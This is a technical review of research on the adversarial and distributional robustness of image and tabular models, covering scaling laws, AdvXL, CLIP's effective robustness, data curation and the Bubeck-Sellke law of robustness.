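By 2023 adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was using large networks and tens of millions of images, with little guidance on how to divide the computing between them. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, fitted scaling laws to hundreds of training runs to work this out. They varied three inputs:

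- the size of the network, from 6 to 316 million parameters
- the number of generated training images, from 5 to 100 million
- the quality of those images, which they varied by using three generators and different numbers of generation steps

They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match. Their datasets had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. With rare exceptions, each run used each image only once, so the fit reflects the value of new images, not repeated ones.

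For a network with N parameters and D training images, one of their fitted equations is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

Here L is the loss, which combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is what remains when both are unlimited. Image quality enters through B′ and E′:

B′ = B × (1 + FID)^q and E′ = E × (1 + FID)^p

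The remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs. In the fitted formula, poorer images raise the lowest loss that any amount of data can reach. That loss was 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the equation's main constants from 40 runs on their best images, and its two quality constants from runs on three other sets. The equation accurately predicted the loss on two sets they had left out. It fitted poorly when they included the lowest-quality images, so they also tried a more complex equation in which lower-quality images cause overfitting sooner. That version fitted all seven sets and gave similar forecasts.

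Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a fixed amount allows either a larger network or more images. With good images, it is best to increase both at about the same rate, so ten times the computation should go to a network about three times as large and about three times as many images. For the poorest images, a simpler fit suggests that the same increase should go to a network more than five times as large and less than twice as many images, because extra images of that quality add little.

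According to the fitted laws, the record-holding network of 2023 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, which let them train on about three times as many images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Some of the gain may have come from the new training set itself, which also had more unique images, of slightly higher quality.

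With more compute, a network trained on 500 million samples reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unattacked images. They included 300 million different generated images, and about one in eight samples was an original CIFAR-10 image. Another network, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7% under attack.

The equations also predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computing. Matching human performance, which the researchers also estimate at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This is hundreds of millions of times the computing used for their best model.

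The details of a forecast that far beyond the data deserve little confidence. The equations also describe only one family of networks, the WideResNets, trained with one method. A better design would have different constants, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress depends on more efficient methods rather than on scale alone.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

If accuracy stops at 90%, the remaining errors could come from a fault in the equations or from the test itself. To check the test, Bartoldson and colleagues collected the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4, which can interpret images, tried to classify them. The three people later classified the unaltered versions too.

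The people averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images and did substantially better on the unaltered ones. Assuming they would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. GPT-4 was correct on 44.12% of the difficult images, which gives 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed anything clear, but in 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. For example, an attack on a picture of a horse could make it look like another animal. Calling the model's answer an error in such cases makes little sense, because robustness only concerns changes that should not alter the correct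 answer. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is some evidence for that ceiling, but it may be partly a coincidence. The study had only three participants, all from the research team, and they also misclassified some of the unaltered images. The attacks targeted the model, so the human score doesn't measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool them. Still, the study gives good reason to think that 100% is the wrong target for this test and that some of the remaining gap is unrelated to training data.

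The number of invalid images probably depends on the model under attack. An attack on an ordinary network usually succeeds with a change that people barely notice. An attack on a highly robust network has to alter features that the network shares with human vision, so it is more likely to change what people see in the image. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training can also create invalid images. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches the network a label that no longer fits the image.

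### A billion web images

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels on a side. ImageNet, with larger photographs and 1,000 classes, is a harder test, and researchers usually limit attacks on it to 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a method that makes adversarial training practical for models with a billion parameters and datasets of more than a billion images.

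AdvXL saves computation through a long first stage of training that uses small images, often 84 or 112 pixels on a side, and makes each adversarial example in only one or two steps. A much shorter second stage uses 224-pixel images and three-step attacks. In a trial on ImageNet, pretraining on 112-pixel images instead of full-size ones cut pretraining computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points.

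The web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL trains the network to match each attacked image with its own caption rather than another image's. A separate language network, kept fixed during training, converts the captions into lists of numbers. To classify an image, the model picks the class name that matches it best.

The largest model has about a billion parameters. The first stage of its training used 5.12 billion images, counting repeats, from DataComp-1B, a filtered web collection of about 1.3 billion captioned images. The model reached 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack. The previous best was 59.6%, from a network trained on ImageNet alone with about a fifteenth as much compute. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose, from 78.9% to 83.9%.

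AdvXL trained only against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, but the model's robustness carried over to attacks that limit the overall size of the change and can concentrate it on a few pixels. When the limit applied to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, robust accuracy was 70.4%, about 14 points higher than for the best earlier model trained against the same per-pixel attacks. When the limit applied to the sum of the absolute changes, robust accuracy was 46.7%, a gain of about 13 points. This is helpful because real attackers need not keep to the limit used in training. However, all three attacks involve small numerical changes to pixels, so the results don't show that the model withstands unfamiliar cameras or backgrounds.

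Ordinary pretraining on web images doesn't protect a model against adversarial attacks. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, labels 76.6% of ImageNet images correctly without any training on ImageNet's labels, but 0% under attacks of 4/255. In *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the best existing version of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet reached 42.5% under attack. A new model trained adversarially throughout its pretraining on DataComp-1B reached 60.0%, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. The new model was also larger and took larger images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But the large difference suggests that brief adversarial fine-tuning on a small dataset is a poor substitute for adversarial training on broad data.

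### The leading results in 2025 and 2026

The highest robust accuracy reported for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 appears to be 74.97%, by Wu and colleagues in 2025. They trained a transformer with 302 million parameters on the existing 50 million generated images from the 2023 paper, which are fewer and slightly worse than those of Bartoldson and colleagues. The improvement came from a different kind of network and much longer training. The transformer scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes and almost three points more after 10,000.

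RobustBench doesn't list this model and still ranked the 73.71% model first in spring 2026. Adding MeanSparse to the 73.71% model had raised its score to 75.28% under the standard AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced it to 73.10%. Small differences at the top of the leaderboard can therefore reflect how well the attack suits a model rather than how robust the model is.

CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes, so each class has 500 images instead of 5,000. Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100. The leading model on RobustBench, also trained with 50 million generated images, reaches 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues reported 44.07%. Telling 100 classes apart is harder than telling 10 apart, but the generator is also trained on far fewer images of each class. A similar shortage of training images may be a problem when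 generating medical images of rare diseases.

No published result seems to have passed AdvXL's 71.0% on ImageNet at 4/255. Much research on robust networks still uses smaller models. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet.

### Separating volume from quality, model size and computing

Most record-setting models came from increasing several things at once. The AdvXL experiments by Wang and colleagues partly separate the effects. Their results are for a 20-step attack at 4/255, and the table gives compute relative to the first row. ViT-H is a larger transformer than ViT-L.

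| Network | Different images in the main dataset | Image presentations in first stage | Relative computing | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 1.3 million | 256 million | 1 | 55.0% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 256 million | 1 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | 13 million | 789 million | 2 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | 13 million | 789 million | 3.7 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | 400 million | 2.56 billion | 5.2 | 62.2% |
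| ViT-H | 1.3 billion | 5.12 billion | 15.6 | 68.2% |

Using ten times as many different images with the same amount of computing added only 1.1 points. If each further tenfold increase added the same amount, gaining ten points from extra images alone would take about a billion times the data. Training for longer on the larger dataset added twice as much. More computing and a larger model weren't enough by themselves either. On the smallest dataset, ViT-H scored 54.8%, slightly below ViT-L, and training ViT-L for longer on it brought diminishing gains. A large and varied dataset seems valuable mainly because it lets a bigger network keep improving for longer.

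The six-point jump between the last two rows has several possible causes, including the larger network, twice as many image presentations and a difference in dataset quality. DataComp-1B is a selection from a pool of 12.8 billion images, while the 400-million-image collection had lighter filtering.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion about a different kind of robustness. They tested 36 vision models, most of them without adversarial training, on visible alterations such as patterned masks, colour changes, blur and artistic styles. These alterations resemble corrupted inputs more than attacks computed against a particular model. They measured the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after an alteration.

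In an analysis of training data alone, each tenfold increase in data went with a reduction of 3.16 percentage points in the failure rate. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When the analysis included both data and model size, a tenfold increase in data went with a reduction of only 0.46 points, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in parameters. These are correlations across existing models with different designs and training methods, so they don't show what would happen if a developer changed one factor. The best model in the study, DINOv2-G, was also one of the largest, and it was trained on a curated collection of 142 million images. Its failure rate of 10.3% was slightly lower than those of two models trained on about 155 times as many web images.

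AdvXL used about a thousand times as many images as the 2017 network trained on ImageNet alone, and its accuracy under attack was still below the 77.5% that the earlier network reached on unaltered images. This fits the claim that robustness to adversarial examples needs far more data, at least with current methods. However, AdvXL also used a much larger network and far more computing, so its robustness cannot be attributed to the extra images alone. On CIFAR-10, better image generators, networks and training schedules raised robust accuracy by more than 17 points after 2020 without any new photographs, so better methods might also reduce the number of images needed on ImageNet.

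## 2019 to 2026: natural shifts and web-scale pretraining

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks, but most models are more likely to receive photographs that are blurred or have unfamiliar backgrounds, or drawings of things that their training data shows only in photographs. By 2019 researchers could test whether ordinary training on far more images helps with such changes, because Facebook had released image classifiers pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures.

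### A billion Instagram pictures

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (Orhan, 2019) compared two networks of the same design, one trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and the other trained first on the noisily labeled Instagram pictures and then on ImageNet.

The main test applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's test images. The score expresses a model's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, a much older network, so lower is better. The first copy scored 66.6, and the one with Instagram pretraining scored 51.7. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 79.3% to 82.2%. A second version of the score, which counts only the errors that corruption adds, fell from 91.1 to 65.6, so the rise in ordinary accuracy doesn't explain the gain. Larger networks trained on the same Instagram pictures lowered the main score to 45.7.

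The extra images gave almost no protection against an attacker. The Instagram model kept 34.4% accuracy under a ten-step attack, which is high for a model without adversarial training, but only 0.1% under a fifty-step attack of the same size. An adversarially trained network still had 47.9%.

Orhan also tested the network on images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People classify such images by shape about 96% of the time. The extra training pictures raised the network's rate from 26% to 39%, and Orhan doubts that more data alone would close the rest of the gap.

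### Why most models fall on one line

A test of natural shift needs new photographs. The most thoroughly studied example is ImageNetV2, a second test set that researchers built by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Every standard model does worse on it than on the original test set.

Taori and colleagues found that the size of the loss is almost perfectly predictable. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard ImageNet models against each other and fitted a curve, β, which gives the accuracy on new images that normally goes with a given accuracy on the old ones. Effective robustness is a model's height above that curve:

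effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − β(accuracy on ordinary images)

Suppose models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 6 points. A model that scores 80% and 68% has none if models with 80% on ImageNet usually score 68% on ImageNetV2.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to see how widely such a pattern holds. The models ranged from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, and the shifts included satellite images from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. After a standard rescaling of the two accuracies, most models lay close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of the dataset, the line explained 99.7% of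 the variation.

More data of the same kind moved models along the line but not above it. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10, and all the networks fell on the same line as those trained on the full set. Taori and colleagues found the same with subsets of ImageNet as small as one thirty-second of the full set. Larger subsets raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 only as much as the gain in ImageNet accuracy would predict.

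Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on bell-shaped classes like those of the 2018 theorem. Take a linear classifier whose boundary passes midway between the two classes. Let z be the distance from a class centre to the boundary, in standard deviations of the noise. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(z), the share of a bell curve that lies below z. Now suppose that a shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. The new distance is

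z′ = (α/γ) × z

The factor α/γ depends only on the shift, so it is the same for every classifier. A plot of z′ against z is therefore a straight line. With α/γ = 0.75, a classifier with 84.1% accuracy (z = 1) drops to 77.3%, and one with 97.7% (z = 2) drops to 93.3%. More training data can raise z but does not change α/γ.

If the class centres also move in a random direction, the points scatter around the line, but only slightly when the data have many dimensions. The scatter is larger when the noise grows more in some directions than in others, because the shift then affects some classifiers more than others. This fits the experiments, where adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images was one of the shifts that broke the pattern.

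Another exception was Camelyon17, a collection of small tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to say whether each image contains tumour. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not restore the correlation between accuracy at familiar hospitals and accuracy at the new one. Heavy augmentation reduced the variation in scores but didn't eliminate it.

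Data from a different source sometimes lifted a model above the line, though usually not far. In tests by Taori and colleagues, a network pretrained on the billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points, and one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 reached 2.1 points. Another, trained on JFT-300M, the 300 million web images Sun and colleagues used in 2017, was 0.23 points below the line. Taori and colleagues concluded that even a thousand times more data was far from closing the gap, and that progress would probably need new methods.

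### CLIP rises above the line

CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match 400 million web images with their captions, did much better the following year. It can do zero-shot classification, which means it needs only the names of the classes to classify pictures, not labelled examples.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compares CLIP with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts, including sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and objects photographed at unusual angles. A standard ImageNet network made five times as many mistakes on these pictures as on ImageNet's own test set. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted pictures by up to 75%.

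Training on ImageNet then removed most of this advantage. The researchers kept CLIP's network fixed and fitted a simple classifier to its output, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted images fell slightly. Accuracy fell by 2.8 points on sketches and 4.7 on artistic renditions, and clearly improved only on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. When the researchers used fewer labelled images, from one to 128 per class, the advantage shrank as the number grew.

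In this case, more data lowered effective robustness. The added images all came from one narrow source, and the classifier learned patterns from them that hold in ImageNet but not elsewhere. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a milder version of the same effect. Fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than zero-shot ones but still clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet.

Part of CLIP's advantage comes from how effective robustness is defined. An ordinary classifier is trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet's test set resembles its training data and sketches do not. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet specifically, and its web images probably included plenty of sketches. A small gap between its scores on ImageNet and on sketches therefore doesn't show that CLIP copes well with pictures unlike any it was trained on. The gains were also limited to natural shifts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot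 Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) finds that CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models on the other kinds of test in the study.

### Isolating the cause

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the captions, the wording used to name classes at test time, the training loss, and the source of the images.

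For the effect of dataset size, they relied on subset experiments by Taori, Miller and their colleagues, in which changing only the size moved models along the line.

To test whether captions made CLIP robust, researchers needed a single set of images with both captions and class labels. Much of ImageNet originally came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of its training images. They then trained one network on the captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the class labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Replacing the caption-trained model's language network with OpenAI's, which had been trained on 400 million captions, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

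The wording used at test time didn't explain the gains either. Over a hundred variations in prompts and class names changed accuracy substantially, but any apparent gain in robustness was no larger than mixing the model's answers with random guesses would produce. (Random guessing is equally accurate on every test set, so mixing it in shrinks the accuracy gap between test sets while making the model worse.) The training loss also didn't explain the gains. CLIP uses a contrastive loss, which trains a network to give matching items similar representations and other items different ones, but networks trained with such losses on ImageNet's images alone had little or no effective robustness.

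The source of the images was the only factor with a large effect. YFCC-15M contains about 15 million captioned Flickr photographs, and CLIP models trained on it are well above the ImageNet line. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the same photographs without their captions. They then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million photographs whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained with every caption, and its effective robustness was similar. The captions mattered only because they made it easy to gather varied images without labelling them by hand.

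*Interpreting CLIP* adds some support for this. Models pretrained on web collections ranging from about 12 million to 2 billion images were all robust to the ImageNet shifts, but models trained on Fang and colleagues' captioned ImageNet images were not.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to diversity, but they changed the source of the images without measuring how diverse each source was. The evidence on volume comes from random subsets of one fixed collection, whereas a larger web collection is usually also more varied, with more rare objects and unusual views. Volume may therefore help indirectly by adding variety, even if more images of the same kind would not.

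### Mixing sources

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether combining several good data sources would improve robustness further. The researchers trained CLIP models on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million captioned images. The sources included Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock.

No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the most effective robustness on objects seen from unusual angles. On ImageNetV2, all six sources fell on the same line. Wikipedia's images, though carefully curated, did not consistently do better than sources with very little filtering.

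The researchers combined 7.5 million Flickr images with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection drawn from across the web. The resulting models fell on a line between the lines for models trained on 15 million images from each source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million images from both sources gave nearly the same line as the 15-million mixture, so doubling the data did not make up for the dilution.

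Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models also gave results on the same line as models trained on the mixture. A developer could therefore estimate how robust a combined dataset would make a model without training on it.

Mixing data sources can still be useful despite these results. They concern effective robustness, and a larger mixture can still improve accuracy by moving models further along the line. The mixture also does worse only than the best source for a particular shift. A developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't choose that source in advance, and may reasonably prefer a mixture that is second best for every shift. The experiments used one modest network design and fairly small datasets, so the pattern may not hold for much larger models and datasets.

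### What a small data budget can reach

Few fields have hundreds of millions of images. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked how robust a model could be if it was trained on a small dataset of images chosen for the task. They built a dataset called JANuS by collecting images of 100 ImageNet classes from four sources. They mainly measured average accuracy on four shifted test sets, not effective robustness.

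The table gives their results for ResNet-50, a standard network design. The smallest dataset has about 120,000 images.

| Training images | Size relative to smallest | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes from ImageNet | 1 | 87.0% | 42.4% |
| The same plus OpenImages | 2 | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| 100 classes from ImageNet plus LAION | 4 | 90.1% | 57.0% |
| JANuS mixture | 10 | 90.8% | 65.5% |
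| JANuS mixture plus more from Flickr | 20 | 92.7% | 70.2% |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 classes | 10 | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| ImageNet-21K and ImageNet | 100 | 93.9% | 53.8% |

Trained on 2.4 million images, the network was about as accurate and as robust on these classes as OpenAI's CLIP version of ResNet-50, which had trained on 400 million, about 167 times as many. Much of that difference comes from the narrower task, because every image in JANuS was meant to show one of the 100 classes, while CLIP's images cover almost anything people post online.

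The same caution applies to the ImageNet rows. Full ImageNet's poor results against JANuS don't prove that variety is better than volume, because JANuS has more relevant images as well as more sources. Full ImageNet is ten times the size of the smallest set but has about the same number of images for each tested class.

The first five rows have a related problem, since the larger datasets also include data from other sources. Between the second and fourth rows, ordinary accuracy barely changed while accuracy under shift rose by 14 points. Judging by the subset experiments, more data alone would not normally produce that pattern, so the new sources probably caused much of the gain.

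Feuer and colleagues also surveyed more than 650 existing models and found that the choice of network sometimes made a very large difference. VGG-16, an older design, and VOLO-D5, a recent one, were both trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, yet their accuracies on sketches were 25% and 55%. Some newer designs no longer followed the accuracy line. Even so, the researchers concluded that adding data was probably the most reliable way to improve accuracy under shift. Their experiments support that conclusion about accuracy, but they are weaker evidence that the volume of data caused the improvement, because the extra images often came from new places.

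### Thirty-six models and two slopes

The 2025 study of 36 vision models by Zimmerli and colleagues covers the widest range of dataset sizes, from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a failure rate 3.16 points lower on visibly altered images. When the fit also included model size, the reduction was only 0.46 points for a tenfold increase in data, compared with 12.53 points for a tenfold increase in parameters.

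These two slopes have wildly different implications. By the formula k = 10^(g/s), lowering the failure rate by 10 points would take

10^(10/3.16) ≈ 1,500 times the data on the first slope, and

10^(10/0.46) ≈ 10^21.7 times on the second.

A developer starting from ImageNet would need about 1.8 billion images in the first case, fewer than several existing collections contain, and more than 10^27 in the second, which is impossible. By the same equation, a network with about six times as many parameters would achieve the same gain.

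The slopes differ because dataset size and model size were correlated, at 0.59 on logarithmic scales. In the study's list, models trained on ten times as many images were about 1.6 times as large on average. At 12.53 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that difference in size accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.16 points that the first fit showed for a tenfold increase in images.

Zimmerli and colleagues used principal components to fit data and model size jointly. They replaced these two correlated measures with two uncorrelated combinations, fitted a straight line, and converted the result back. If the fit keeps both combinations, it gives the same slopes as an ordinary regression on data and model size. It can't correct for other differences between the models, including image resolution and image quality, so it doesn't show that data hardly matter.

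Because the slope is so small, slight changes in it also alter the forecast enormously. If the slope were 1 point per tenfold increase instead of 0.46, the multiple would fall from 10^21.7 to 10^10. At 2 points, it would be 100,000. A sample of 36 dissimilar models isn't enough to estimate the slope that precisely.

The last two rows of the table, from the same study, give a better idea of what extra images do because each compares two versions of one network.

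| Comparison | Fewer failures per tenfold increase in data | Data needed for 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 models, data only | 3.16 points | 1,500 times |
| All 36 models, with model size | 0.46 points | 10^21.7 times |
| Models trained on web-crawled images | 4.40 points | 190 times |
| One CLIP network, 400 million and 2.5 billion images | 3.5 points | 700 times |
| One BEiTv2 network, 1.2 million and 14 million images | 5.0 points | 100 times |

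In the two same-network comparisons, the failure rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3% and from 25.4% to 20.1%. Model size can't explain either gain. Zimmerli and colleagues also report that, for a given CLIP design, models trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust. Two pairs are too few for a reliable slope, and the larger BEiTv2 dataset also had many more categories. But these results make 10^21.7 very hard to believe as an estimate of what a developer would need.

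Zimmerli and colleagues nevertheless argue that curation matters more than volume. Their best example is DINOv2, which had the lowest failure rate although its curated training set was far smaller than those of the web-trained models that came closest to it. They also fitted separate lines for web-crawled and other datasets. The slopes were almost identical, but at a given number of images, models trained on web-crawled data failed six to seven percentage points more often. On those lines, it would take about 29 times as many web-crawled images to reach the same robustness.

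DINOv2's results suggest that curation improves robustness, but they don't isolate its effect. Unlike the web-trained models it beat, DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels. Its largest version also has over a billion parameters, and smaller versions trained on the same curated images were less robust. A proper test would train the same network by the same method on curated and uncurated sets of equal size.

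Filtering can even cause new weaknesses. A CLIP model trained on 2 billion images that an automatic filter had selected for quality did better on most tests than a model trained on 400 million less strictly filtered images, but it did worse when masks hid much of the picture. Under the heaviest circular mask, it failed on 87.7% of images, compared with 83.0% for the other model. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that the filter may have removed pictures of partly hidden objects, leaving the model too few to learn from.

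Failure rates also differ greatly between kinds of change, which the average doesn't show. The BEiTv2 model trained on 1.2 million images had a slightly lower average failure rate than the CLIP model trained on 400 million, but on artistic renditions BEiTv2 failed 35.2% of the time and CLIP only 9.5%. Web collections contain paintings, cartoons and embroidery, while ImageNet is mostly photographs. Across the 36 models, failures on artistic renditions fell much more steeply with dataset size than failures on noise, blur and other corruptions, which are rare in most training sets.

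None of the slopes apply to attacks computed against a particular model, which Orhan's Instagram networks could not withstand despite their resistance to corruption.

### Tables of data in 2026

Many practical models learn from tables, with one row per loan applicant, delivery or flight. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine models pretrained on large collections of real or artificial tables. Given a set of labelled rows, such a model predicts the labels of new ones without further training.

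The researchers measured how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Scores were 0.003 to 0.060 lower under shift. The smallest drop was in predicting whether people had voted, when the labelled rows came from other American regions and the test rows from the South. The largest was in predicting which children had high blood lead, when the test rows came from households at a different level of poverty. Models that did better on familiar rows also tended to do better on shifted ones, much as in the image experiments. Broad pretraining had not removed the gap, but the study didn't vary the amount of data, so it can't show how quickly more would help.

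In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) varied the number of training rows from 10,000 to about ten million on eight prediction tasks, including weather, cooking times and flight delays. They kept the test rows the same, and in most tasks these came from a later period than the training rows.

More training rows usually improved predictions under shift, and in some tasks the gains continued up to the largest size tested. In the weather task, the error above a fixed minimum followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in data removed about a third of it. Financial forecasts stopped improving at around a million rows.

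Larger networks did better on rows from the same period as the training data, and their advantage grew with the amount of data. On later rows, where the data had shifted, a network with about 100,000 parameters was usually as good as a much larger one. In the vision models of Zimmerli and colleagues, by contrast, size had the stronger association with robustness.

Beyond about a million rows, extra training data could also do harm. Developers normally hold back some validation data to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When the validation rows came from the same period as the training rows, more training data sometimes kept improving performance on that period while making it worse on later ones. The effect was clearest for neural networks on the weather, flight and cooking tasks. When the relatively small validation set came from a later period, performance under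 shift generally held steady or improved as the training set grew.

Using such rows as additional examples was less effective. In one experiment, the researchers drew training rows only from flights between March and December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted air travel, and tested on flights from 2024. Adding labelled flights from 2023 improved a tabular foundation model's predictions, but the predictions still got worse as the number of 2020 flights increased. A small neural network that used the 2023 flights only for validation was generally more stable.

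## 2021 to 2026: the theorem that a robust fit needs a larger model

The 2018 theorem concerns the number of training examples and places no limit on the size of the model. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training set robustly. An ordinary fit of n examples takes about n parameters. They proved that, for a broad class of data, a robust fit takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input.

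### The Lipschitz constant

Their measure of robustness is the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change as its input changes. For a model f, it is the smallest number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for every pair of inputs. Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the output for some image is +1. An attacker has to lower the output by 1 to change the answer, which means moving the image by a distance of at least 1/L. If L is 2, no change shorter than 0.5 can succeed. If L is 20, a change of 0.05 might. (The theorem scales inputs so that their typical length is about 1.)

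A small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees robustness, but a large one doesn't prove that a model is fragile, because the constant is the model's steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs far from any real image.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem assumes noisy labels, so that two identical inputs can have different labels. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. Even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² on new data. A model whose training error is lower than this, at σ² − ε, must have fitted some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke prove that, with high probability, every such model with p parameters has

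L ≥ constant × (ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. With n parameters, L is at least of order √d. Bringing it down to a constant takes about nd parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including bell curves and points spread evenly over a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere:

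probability that f(x) is at least t from its average ≤ 2 × exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

The constant c depends on the distribution. With d = 784, c = 1 and L = 1, the function is within 0.1 of its average on at least 96% of inputs.

Suppose the n examples have random labels of +1 and −1, and a function is chosen before the labels are seen. To fit them, it must equal +1 on about half of the examples and −1 on the rest. Its average can't be close to both values, so it takes at least one of them rarely, with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). About n/2 examples need that rare value, so the chance of fitting them all is roughly exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.

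A model with p parameters offers many functions to choose from. If each parameter can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000^p candidates, and the chance that any of them fits is at most

1,000^p × exp(−nd/L²) = exp(6.9p − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/(6.9p), which gives the bound. The full proof uses a grid of parameter values fine enough that every model is close to one on the grid, which introduces the logarithmic factors.

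The bound of nd parameters is also nearly the best possible. In high dimensions, random inputs are usually far apart, so a model can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training example. Such a model needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the d coordinates and the label of every example.

### MNIST and ImageNet

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values don't look like digits, so the images vary in far fewer independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore replace d with a smaller effective dimension. The table shows how much this matters, and its last two rows apply the same formula to other plausible inputs.

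| Training set | Examples | Dimension | n × d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all pixels | 60,000 | 784 | 47 million |
| MNIST, effective dimension | 60,000 | 15 to 150 | 0.9 to 9 million |
| Full ImageNet, all values | 14 million | 200,000 | 2.8 trillion |
| Full ImageNet, effective dimension | 14 million | about 700 to 7,000 | 10 to 100 billion |
| Full ImageNet, lower published estimate | 14 million | 40 | 560 million |
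| Usual ImageNet training set | 1.2 million | about 700 to 7,000 | 0.8 to 8 billion |

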